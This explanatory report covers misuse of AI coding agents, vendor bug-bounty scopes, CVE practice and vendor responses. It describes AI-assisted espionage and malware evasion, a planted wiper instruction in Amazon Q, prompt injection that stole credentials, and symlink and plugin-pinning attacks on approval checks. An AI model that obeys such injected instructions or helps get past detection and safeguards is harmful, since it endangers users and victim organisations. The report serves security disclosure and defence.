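The cover story worked long enough for the campaign to begin, but Anthropic's systems eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days the company investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

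### How strong is the evidence?

Security researchers complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign. Threat reports usually include indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, which other organisations can search for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that this one had none and that existing tools could detect the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that had information-sharing agreements with it.

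Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the model's output was. Anthropic's percentage doesn't resolve these questions, because a model could do most of the steps in an attack that ordinary automated tools would have completed just as quickly.

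The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta released open-source models, so it had a commercial interest too.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely monitored model when they could build their own. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, to send a message to Washington. They may instead have wanted the best tool and expected their cover story to last longer.

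These criticisms give little reason to doubt that the misuse happened. Anthropic had direct access to the requests and Claude's answers, so it was well placed to know what people asked its model to do. It had a less direct view of what happened inside the victims' networks and of who was behind the accounts, so outside confirmation would help most with those claims.

Outsiders can see an attack but usually not the tools behind it. In October 2025 the security company Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group it believed was linked to China was using language models. It inferred this from the campaign's speed and variety and from some nonsensical decisions, and it published indicators that others could check.

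### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its section on cyberattacks includes five groups that attacked other organisations:

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 | Emails from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 national identity records |
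| Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | About 50 | Student data, citizens' records and access to a retailer's live systems |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Total not given | Data from about 200 customers of one software company and thousands of another's |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 organisations |
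| Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies | About 30 in roughly four days | A vendor's keys to several companies' models, taken before that campaign |

The spies used Claude to check whether security products detected their malware and to rebuild it until the products no longer did. People mainly stepped in to adjust the Claude Code skills that controlled the process. The students' group had agents search network equipment around the clock for unknown flaws, and in one month they found more than a dozen possible flaws.

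Some attackers had also found ways to handle the false results that had slowed the 2025 campaign. The students' group ran its attack code against laboratory copies of the products, and the criminal targeting AI companies had the agents' findings retested before relying on them. However, people still usually chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so more autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more harmful.

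This report includes indicators of compromise, as Maier (2026) notes in *AI in the Crosshairs*, and so addresses part of the earlier criticism. The Russian case also has some outside support, because in July Microsoft had already described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi.

But Anthropic explains what these attackers did in much more detail than how they got past Claude's refusals. The cases are therefore good evidence that people misused coding agents in real attacks, but weaker evidence about which jailbreaks work outside the lab. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases, and says they aren't typical.

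In a broader study of more ordinary misuse, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cybersecurity rules. Automated safeguards or its investigators had identified the accounts. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That figure counts accounts rather than attacks. One person may have had several accounts, and some of the malware may never have reached a victim.

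### The Amazon Q extension

The July 2025 compromise of Amazon Q, Amazon's code assistant, was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software before it reaches its users. People sometimes call it a jailbreak, but it didn't require getting the model past a refusal.

A hacker claimed to have submitted a change to the public repository for Amazon Q's VS Code extension on 13 July and then received administrator credentials, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). The hacker added an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the extension with this instruction on 17 July, as version 1.84.0.

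AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the compromise to an access token in the extension's build system. The token had too many permissions, which let the hacker add code that went into the release automatically. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running. It replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. The flaw is CVE-2025-8217.

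The last part of the plan resembled prompt injection, except that the instruction arrived inside the client rather than in a project file or web page the assistant read. Workspace trust and permission prompts offer little protection against this, because someone who can change the client can also change its checks. Protection has to come earlier, from limiting what the build system's token can do and having a person review every change before release.

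The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that figure doesn't show how many people received the malicious version. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, which broke the story, described the risk as low. The hacker told the outlet that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and claimed to have broken the code on purpose.

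Amazon's response drew more criticism than the flaw did. Amazon withdrew the malicious version without telling users, and in its first statement said they didn't need to do anything more. In a bulletin dated 23 July and updated two days later, AWS instead told them to stop using version 1.84.0 and install the new one. The AWS commentary site Last Week in AWS doubted that Amazon could know that no customer had lost data, because any deletions would have been recorded only on the user's own machine.

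The syntax error is stronger evidence that nothing was deleted than an absence of complaints, because code that can't run can't delete anything. AWS found the error itself, but it also published a fingerprint of the faulty version, so anyone who kept a copy can confirm that they have the right file and test the claim.

### Stolen and resold access

Apex used its own Copilot account when it captured a login token and reportedly got around usage limits. Criminals do something similar with other people's accounts, often by stealing API keys, which let a program call a hosted model at the customer's expense. Developers sometimes leave these keys in public code or inside mobile apps, where anyone can find them.

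In December 2024, Microsoft went to court over a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes how the network's members allegedly found customers' credentials in public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They then altered what the services could do and resold the access, with instructions for making harmful content. The buyers mostly wanted sexual images, including fake images of celebrities. The case wasn't about code, but the same type of credentials can give access to a model that writes malware.

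Microsoft first sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let it seize a website that the network depended on, and some members then blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to criminal investigators. Even if a lawsuit takes down a reseller's website and worries its customers, the stolen credentials keep working until somebody cancels them.

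In Anthropic's 2026 cases, attackers both sold stolen keys and used them in their own operations. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the victim's name. If the provider bans the account, it may cut off an innocent customer while the attacker switches to another key.

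The criminal who attacked AI companies used prompt injection to steal keys. Malicious instructions in material sent to a vendor's automated testing system made it reveal its credentials. The attacker then tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from its customers' systems and that the attacker never got into Anthropic's own systems.

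One group advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic logins for resale. Other criminals distributed fake versions of Claude Code that collected every password and login token they could find on the machine.

### What the public record can't show

Almost all the evidence about misuse of coding agents comes from the companies that provide the models, much of it from Anthropic. This doesn't show that Claude is misused more than its competitors, because a company that publishes less may have just as much misuse. OpenAI also published a report in October 2025 on malicious uses of its models, including for basic malware prototypes.

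The 832 banned accounts are only the ones Anthropic caught, so nobody can calculate from them how common misuse is or how often attempts succeed. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on a private computer leaves no record with a provider. If the number of banned accounts rises next year, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or both.

Providers also have mixed incentives about disclosing attacks. A dramatic report can advertise a model's abilities and support a case for regulation, but admitting that safeguards failed can worry customers. Outsiders can't tell how these incentives affect which cases become public.

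The most encouraging finding in Anthropic's 2026 report is that none of the cyberattack cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may well have helped. But Fable 5 was available only from June, near the end of the reporting period, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had found.

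## Where are flaws reported, and which reports do vendors accept?

A researcher who finds a flaw in a code assistant has to work out which company owns the faulty part. That company then decides whether the finding counts under its rules as a security flaw, a problem with the model's answers, or neither. The main vendors generally accept reports of flaws in the software itself. They are more selective about prompt injection, and they mostly exclude jailbreaks from their public bounty programmes.

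| Company | Where reports go | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programmes; flaws in the VS Code extension go to Microsoft | No rule on malware requests; off-topic chat is ineligible | Only with a concrete security impact | $500 in one Copilot case |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Security Response Center | Handled as content issues, without a severity rating | Rated by the damage it allows | $4,000 to $30,000 for consumer Copilot products (2024 rules) |
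| Anthropic | HackerOne for software; separate channels for jailbreaks | Bounty for universal jailbreaks on biological threats | No general rule; $100 in one case | Up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI | Separate security and safety bounties | Only in private campaigns | If it causes harm and works at least half the time | Up to $7,500 for safety reports; $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology |
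| Google | AI bounty programme; feedback button for harmful content | Out of scope | Out of scope by itself, but Google has paid when it led to code running | Up to $30,000 |
| Cursor | Email or HackerOne | No mention on its security page | Generally out of scope if the malicious material was already in the project | No amounts on its security page |

Amazon, which makes Amazon Q and an AI editor called Kiro, directs security reports to AWS's own security team.

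### Why most bounties leave out jailbreaks

Google began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023 but excluded jailbreaks from the start. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, so its effect on users is hard to assess. Google pays whoever reports a bug first, but it struggles to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same bug. And any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so removing them all may be impossible.

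The argument about sessions is weak for code assistants, because spyware written by a model can harm people who have never used the product, even if the user's own session is unaffected. The other two reasons are harder to rebut, because a bounty works best when each payment leads to one repair.

Flaws in a model's behaviour are also hard to reproduce. Google's staff can't always tell whether a report is wrong, their own test is wrong, or the flaw appears only once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

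Google opened a dedicated AI bounty programme in October 2025 and again excluded jailbreaks and prompt injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask people to report harmful content through each product's feedback button, because it records the model version and context that Google's safety teams need. Those details make a problem easier to reproduce, but researchers earn nothing for reports sent this way.

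In practice, Google does pay for some prompt injections. In November 2025, Willison (2025) noted that Google listed two results of prompt injection in its AI editor Antigravity, data theft and unauthorised code execution, as known issues that earned no reward. CyberScoop reports that Google later paid for a prompt injection that ran code even in the editor's Secure Mode. Pillar Security reported it on 6 January 2026, and Google fixed it on 28 February. Google probably treated this attack differently because it broke a protection that Google had explicitly offered users.

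Bounty programmes also receive a flood of reports written with AI. According to SecurityWeek, some organisations are overwhelmed, and one programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, stopped accepting new reports. A broader scope would attract more reports written with AI. But reports about AI flaws don't seem to be unusually poor. Google's programme received more than 140 reports in its first year, and about one in six led to a fix, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties.

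Cursor's scope is narrow for a different reason. Its *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* explains that customers choose which projects, rules and tools to bring into the editor, and that Cursor gives them controls for managing the risk. Cursor therefore generally excludes flaws that depend on malicious material already present in them. Prompt injection nearly always arrives in such material, so a strict reading of this rule would exclude most such attacks, including some that Cursor has fixed.

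### GitHub's rules for Copilot

GitHub has added exclusions for Copilot as the product has gained agents. Its *Ineligible submissions* now lists twelve, up from six in an earlier version. Most of the new ones describe what an agent is allowed to do.

A prompt injection report may be eligible for a GitHub bounty if it demonstrates a concrete security impact. GitHub's examples include gaining extra privileges, exposing data from another customer or repository, and acting without a confirmation the product requires. GitHub wouldn't pay for a report that a hidden comment made Copilot recommend a badly written library, but it might well pay if the same comment made Copilot reveal the contents of somebody else's private repository.

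This is a sensible way to sort reports, because any text a model reads can influence it. Sorting them this way encourages researchers to look for missing checks around the model, which GitHub can add.

The rule on approvals is more debatable. If a developer accepts a change that Copilot proposed, GitHub attributes the result to the developer's decision, even if planted text influenced the proposal. Yet Microsoft itself acknowledges the habit of approving commands without looking closely, and GitHub would pay nothing for an attack that exploits it.

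The boundary is clearer for the Copilot agent that works on GitHub's servers. It may read everything in the repository where someone has assigned it a task, and it may run that repository's set-up steps. An eligible report has to show the agent reaching something outside that repository, or getting changes into a protected branch without the required review. (A protected branch is a version of the code that GitHub guards against unapproved changes.)

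Extra Copilot usage is eligible only if the researcher also crosses a security boundary, for example by using up another organisation's allowance. Flaws that require local access to a computer are ineligible in all the vendor's products. Apex redirected its own client, which would probably be ineligible on both grounds today.

Off-topic conversations unrelated to programming are also ineligible. That exclusion doesn't cover a request for a keylogger or the programming requests in Kumar and Maple's test, but the rules don't clearly make these findings eligible either. The closest clause covers unauthorised actions that bypass safety controls, and it isn't obvious that a model takes an unauthorised action when it writes malware for the person who asked for it. GitHub could remove the doubt by saying where such reports should go.

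### Tenable's search for the right company

GitHub runs the Copilot service, but Microsoft owns and maintains the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code. Tenable, the security company that had announced plans to buy Apex, encountered this division of responsibility in July 2025.

Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how the extension included a project's file names in the prompt, so the model could treat a file name as an instruction. An attacker could use this to run a program and steal data after a developer opened a malicious project. The attack didn't work every time, and some actions needed the developer's approval. Tenable rated the flaw medium severity.

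| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | Tenable asks GitHub for a contact |
| 15 July | After a second request, GitHub replies that reports must come through HackerOne |
| 16 July | Tenable repeats that it can't use HackerOne and asks for another route |
| 6 August | Tenable notices that Copilot Chat is now open source and that its security file names Microsoft. It sends the report, and Microsoft opens a case the same day |
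| 4 September | Tenable finds messages from 6 and 12 August in Microsoft's portal, asking for screenshots or a video |
| 10 September | Tenable reproduces the attack on a recent version and sends a video |
| 3 October | Microsoft replies that this is not a security vulnerability |
| 6 October | Microsoft asks to see what Tenable plans to publish |
| 20 October | Tenable sends a draft and says the attack still worked that afternoon |
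| 22 October | Microsoft says it is sharing the information with its engineers |

Tenable needed four weeks to reach the company that owned the extension. According to Tenable, GitHub replied on 15 July but only told it to use the portal. Microsoft's first request for evidence then went unread for about four weeks, so Microsoft was not to blame for all of the delay that followed.

Microsoft rejected the report, saying the behaviour fitted the intended design of workspace trust. Tenable therefore told readers not to expect a fix. Windsurf's similar flaw with file names did receive a CVE number, so whether a flaw appears in the public catalogue can depend on who made the editor.

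Under GitHub's current rules, researchers report flaws in the extension directly to Microsoft. This should save the next researcher the first month of the process, but it may not change the outcome. Microsoft now rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without the user doing anything, and as important if the user has to click something. Tenable's attack seems to qualify as important, but Microsoft could still decide that workspace trust is the proper defence.

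Microsoft assesses harmful answers separately, deciding only whether a report is in scope for investigation and giving no severity rating. One of its categories is material that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed to do harm, which could include working malware. But a researcher might not be paid for reporting it, because the AI bounty rules Microsoft published in late 2024 required a severity rating of critical or important. The rules also covered Microsoft's consumer Copilot products and didn't list VS Code.

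### Jailbreak bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic takes reports of flaws in its software, including Claude Code, through HackerOne. Under the rules it published there on 7 May 2026, Anthropic holds developers responsible if they let Claude Code edit files without asking and another program later runs one of those files.

Anthropic also warns in the rules that it is working on a broad fix for the permission prompts that appear before a command runs. It still welcomes reports of ways around them, but will probably close a report as a duplicate if the planned fix would solve the problem. A researcher could therefore earn nothing for a new, genuine bypass.

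Jailbreaks are outside this programme, but Anthropic has a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks. The top reward rose from $15,000 in the programme announced in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025, when Anthropic invited researchers to try to get past unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2025).

By March 2026 the maximum bounty was $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), but the target had narrowed to a confidential set of questions about biology. Researchers apply to join, and those accepted get free access to a model with Anthropic's latest safeguards. People outside the programme can report universal jailbreaks on biological threats through a public form (Anthropic, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

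Under these spring rules, researchers were supposed to use a general email address for model safety, with no stated reward, to report a jailbreak that got Claude to write malware. The biology bounty wouldn't have covered a bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, though that finding would have been at least as relevant to a code assistant as one about biology.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) was a jailbreak contest run inside a code assistant, although it too was about biology. It accepted attacks only in the Codex desktop application and offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five biosafety questions. OpenAI later made this a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

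The contest took place in a coding product but required a single prompt in a fresh chat, so it couldn't have rewarded the long programming session that worked every time in Kumar and Maple's test.

These bounties avoid some of Google's objections by setting a fixed target. It is clear whether a jailbreak gets the model to answer the questions, and requiring it to be universal excludes many small variations. Companies could run similar bounties for code, using a fixed set of malware requests and testing the resulting programs on an isolated computer. They would have to choose the requests carefully because much attack code also has legitimate uses. Participants would also end up with working malware.

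In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty that includes prompt injection. It accepts attacks in which a stranger's text makes a user's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided they work at least 50% of the time. The bounty covers Codex, among other products, and pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

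The 50% threshold saves staff from investigating rare failures, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose an attack works 40% of the time and an attacker plants it in a popular project. If 1,000 developers open the project with an agent, about 400 will be affected, yet the attack would fall below the threshold.

Researchers can also sell their findings to an outside programme, which gives them an alternative when a vendor's scope is too narrow. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, backed by Mozilla, pays $500 for a simple way past a model's refusals. 0DIN also buys flaws in Cursor, Kiro, Antigravity and Windsurf, and pays $5,000 to $15,000 for one that lets an attacker run code. However, 0DIN also uses these findings in products for its own customers, and only the vendor can fix the flaw.

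### Permission to publish and protection from lawsuits

Google asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish. To get a reward, they must give Google time to fix the flaw. Its slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence", and it doesn't otherwise try to control what researchers disclose.

Anthropic also says it supports researchers' right to publish, but in its software rules it tells them to wait for written confirmation. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation, unlike the usual form of coordinated disclosure. The jailbreak bounty is stricter. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it.

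Some secrecy is justified because a published jailbreak may work on other companies' models. But if the details stay secret indefinitely, those companies can't learn from them, and customers can't judge how serious the weakness was.

Researchers may also worry about being sued, since testing can break a product's terms of use or computer-crime laws. Many bounty programmes therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Anthropic's version requires researchers to avoid other people's data, do no more than they need to prove the flaw, and make no threats. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has complied.

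That promise covers research done under the bounty's rules, which put jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear how well the promise protects someone who reports a jailbreak by email. It also binds only Anthropic, and a person who tests a Claude model inside Copilot is using GitHub's service under GitHub's terms.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to use the main federal computer-crime law to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a model will write something harmful, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. A provider can also ban a tester's account, because the tester's requests may look just like a criminal's. Anthropic gives accepted participants special access to avoid this, but independent researchers don't have that protection.

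### Can a jailbreak receive a CVE?

A flaw in a client can receive a CVE number even if the attack begins with prompt injection. *CVE-2025-54130*, an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how Cursor asked for approval before editing certain sensitive files but not before creating them. An attacker could use prompt injection to create such a file and run code. The missing approval was an ordinary software flaw, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3.9.

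Microsoft accepted a flaw in Copilot Chat as a vulnerability even though an attack required the user to have turned on automatic approval of edits. In *CVE-2026-65675 CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, malicious content could make the agent write files outside the folder that the user had opened. Microsoft presumably accepted it because approving edits inside a folder doesn't mean approving them everywhere else.

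Other prompt injection flaws have received no CVE number, even when the vendor paid for the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used planted text to steal access keys and tokens from three agents that work on GitHub projects. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid Guan, but none issued a CVE or a public advisory.

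Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and added a warning to its documentation. The amount matches its current rules, which offer a discretionary $100 for reports that lead to a documentation change. GitHub first said it couldn't reproduce the attack and later paid $500. Guan's main complaint is that people still using an older version may never learn that they are exposed, because security scanners look for CVE numbers.

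This criticism seems fair. Even if the vendors couldn't prevent prompt injection completely, they could have told customers which versions were affected and how to limit an agent's access.

A strict jailbreak, which involves no flaw in the client, is harder to fit into the CVE catalogue. The programme's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, or that allows someone to violate a security policy. The rules also forbid anyone who issues CVE numbers from rejecting a flaw solely because it involves AI or a cloud service, so jailbreaks aren't automatically excluded.

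It is hard to decide whether a provider's ban on writing malware counts as a security policy or is only a condition of using the product. A jailbreak clearly breaks the ban, but the provider's own systems may still be working as intended. Microsoft, Google and some other large vendors issue CVE numbers for their own products, so they usually make this decision first.

Even if a jailbreak qualified for a CVE number, the number would be less useful than one for a flaw in a client, because a scanner would have no installed version to check. It could still help researchers and companies confirm that they are discussing the same technique, especially when the technique works on several models.

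### The case for common rules

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works in Copilot with both Claude and Gemini might need to tell GitHub, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, each of which has its own rules and place to report. In a disclosure policy that it closed in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked researchers to send a separate report to every affected company. Under its current rules, researchers may do so but are not asked to.

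In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose a standard report form and common rules for testers, so that companies get the information they need to reproduce a problem. They also want AI companies to accept reports of a broad range of flaws, including safety problems that aren't conventional security vulnerabilities, and to give good-faith researchers legal protection. Finally, they call for better infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected.

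A coordinating body would have helped Tenable, which spent a month finding out that the extension belonged to Microsoft. It might not have changed Microsoft's decision, because a common reporting form doesn't determine whether a flaw is the vendor's responsibility. A central collection of working jailbreaks would also attract criminals, so the body would need to protect it well and limit who could see the details.

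A broad promise of legal protection for security testers could also help criminals by giving them a better excuse. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025, for example, claimed to be an authorised tester. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring testers to register, use marked accounts and promptly report what they find. Researchers could meet these conditions fairly easily, but criminals would be much less willing to accept them.

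In 2025, CERT/CC, the US centre that coordinates software fixes, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a note on two techniques that worked on services from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. CERT/CC considered the techniques low in severity by themselves but warned that people could use them to obtain malware and other prohibited material. It can publish one warning for many vendors, as it did here, but it can't make any of them change their models.

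### What European law requires

The bounty rules are voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report some flaws in hardware and software products sold in the EU. The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

A company must report a vulnerability in its product when it learns that an attacker is exploiting the flaw. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. All three go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The company must also inform affected users.

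A commercial client such as Cursor or Claude Code would normally count as a software product. The act can also cover processing on a remote server if the product needs that processing to work and the manufacturer is responsible for it. It therefore probably covers a hosted model when the same company makes the client and the model. Coverage is less clear when the client calls another company's model, because the client's maker may not be responsible for how that model was designed.

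A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger the duty by itself. Microsoft, for example, wouldn't have had to report Tenable's finding without reliable evidence that an attacker had used it. The duty also applies only if the company regards the behaviour as a vulnerability in its product, so disputes about what counts as one could continue under the new law.

The act separately requires companies to report severe security incidents, including those that could introduce malicious code into a product. The 2025 compromise of the Amazon Q extension would probably have qualified if the duty had applied then. In that case, Amazon would have had to send an early warning within a day and tell affected users, whom it didn't notify at first.

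Most jailbreaks probably fall outside these duties. The act defines active exploitation as a malicious actor exploiting a vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. A person who gets a coding agent to write malware on their own laptop has violated the provider's rules but may not have broken into anyone's system. If they later use the malware against a hospital, the flaw they exploit may be unrelated to the code assistant.

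The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering that situation. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, including those that lead to deaths or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. Providers might have to report a jailbreak that contributed to such an incident, but they would not have to report one that a researcher discovered before anyone was harmed.

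## How do vendors respond once a report is in?

A vendor that receives a report can repair the faulty check, remove the feature that depends on it or add a warning. It can also reject the report, stop replying or retire the product. Vendors' responses are usually hard to compare because the reports describe different flaws, but researchers sometimes find the same flaw in several code assistants, which makes comparison easier.

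Researchers published three such sets of findings in 2026. GhostApproval affected six products, Plugin4Shell affected four, and a study of the browsers built into code assistants covered five. The table also includes CamoLeak and Cursor's git.exe flaw, which each affect a single product. A dash in the CVE column means there is no confirmed number.

| Flaw and product | Reported | Fixed, or latest published status | CVE | Response |
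|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GhostApproval** | | | | |
| Amazon Q | 5 March 2026 | 27 May 2026 | CVE-2026-12958 | Fix |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February 2026 | 22 May 2026 | Under assessment in July | Fix |
| Cursor | 27 February 2026 | 5 June 2026 | CVE-2026-50549 | Fix |
| Claude Code | 14 February 2026 | Warning present by July 2026; start date disputed | – | Refusal; warning added |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February 2026 | No fix by 8 July 2026 | – | Acknowledgement, then silence |
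| Windsurf | 2 March 2026 | No fix by 8 July 2026 | – | Acknowledgement, then silence |
| **Plugin4Shell** | | | | |
| Claude Code | June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | – | Fix |
| Codex | June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | – | Fix |
| GitHub Copilot | June 2026 | No fix found on 27 September 2026 | – | No fix in the client; partial protection on GitHub's site |
| Gemini CLI | June 2026 | No fix planned | – | Product retired |
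| **Built-in browsers** | | | | |
| Cursor | 10 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 | – | Fix, without a reply |
| GitHub Copilot | Not yet reported when fixed | 13 October 2026 | – | Fix |
| Claude Desktop | 23 July 2026 | Apparently closed by 29 October 2026 | – | Refusal, but another team's report accepted |
| VS Code | Date not published | No fix by 29 October 2026 | – | Refusal |
| Codex | 27 July 2026 | No fix by 29 October 2026 | – | Silence |
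| **Single products** | | | | |
| CamoLeak (Copilot Chat) | June 2025 (discovery) | August 2025 | – | Feature removed |
| git.exe (Cursor) | December 2025 | No fix at publication, about seven months later | – | No fix at publication |

In the table, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cursor each have at least one repair and at least one refusal, unanswered report or missing fix, so a company's general attitude to security doesn't explain much of the variation. Whether the company sees the flaw as its own to repair seems to matter more.

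### GhostApproval: approving the wrong file

A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, possibly in a different folder. A program that opens the link normally opens the other file instead. Developers use links for ordinary purposes, such as sharing one settings file between projects, so a client can't reject them all.

Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes an attack in which a malicious project contains a link with a harmless name that leads to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine. The attacker also plants instructions for the agent to edit the file under that harmless name. The client should work out where the link leads before it asks for approval. Cursor and Google's editor Antigravity showed the link's name instead, so a developer who approved the edit changed the sensitive file. An attacker could use this to gain lasting remote access to the computer, although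 ITPro reports no evidence that anyone has done so.

Other products had worse versions of the flaw. Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote the change to disk before offering to undo or reject it, so the attack could succeed while the developer was still reading. Augment, another coding agent, didn't ask for approval. It also followed links when reading files, and in one test it answered a question about the project by revealing test credentials stored outside the project.

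In Wiz's test, Claude Code asked for approval first, but the prompt gave only the file's harmless name, even though Claude had recognised in its reasoning that the file was a link to a settings file. A better model wouldn't have solved this problem, because the client left out what the model had already identified. The client can also look up a link's destination without using the model.

AWS, Google and Cursor released fixes 83, 85 and 98 days after Wiz's reports, respectively. Wiz calls this prompt, and it is within the few months that coordinated disclosure usually allows. Augment acknowledged its reports in February and promised an update but never provided one. Cognition, which owns Windsurf, took 113 days to confirm that it had received the report. When Wiz published on 8 July, it listed the Augment and Windsurf fixes as in progress.

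Anthropic rejected the report within a day. It said the attack was outside its threat model, the set of dangers a product is designed to resist, because the developer had trusted the folder at the start of the session and then approved the edit. But Wiz later found that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 onward check where a link leads and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file.

On 7 July Anthropic told Wiz that, after an internal review, it had added this warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, which is hard to reconcile with that account. The first version of the warning may have missed the case that Wiz tested. Either way, Anthropic's staff had decided that users should see where a link leads, which makes it harder to defend leaving that information out as a design choice.

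Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* points out, so Wiz was assessing its owner along with five other vendors. Wiz also sells a product that detects this attack. It describes Google's response favourably, but it does the same for Amazon's and Cursor's, and both companies issued CVE numbers that support its findings.

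### Plugin4Shell: a version check that didn't check

Developers extend coding agents with plugins, which they install from online catalogues called marketplaces. A plugin runs with the developer's access to files and company systems. Its owner could change the code after it passes review, so a marketplace can pin the plugin to the reviewed version. The pin is a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one snapshot of the code.

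AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in Git, the software that stores the versions, to supply different code. The agent would install that code but record it as the reviewed version. According to Constantin (2026), a one-line check fixes this by comparing the fetched code's identifier with the pin and stopping the agent if they differ.

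AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything at the time. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the next time the marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the malicious code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before.

The attacker must control the repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and waiting or by taking over somebody else's. AIR had previously planted its own skill, which spread to more than 26,000 agents. It also counted 925 skills hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells a vetted marketplace, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger of open ones. Its claim that this was the first supply-chain vulnerability of AI agents is doubtful, because Amazon Q's extension was compromised a year earlier. But the missing check is easy to confirm, and two vendors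 added it.

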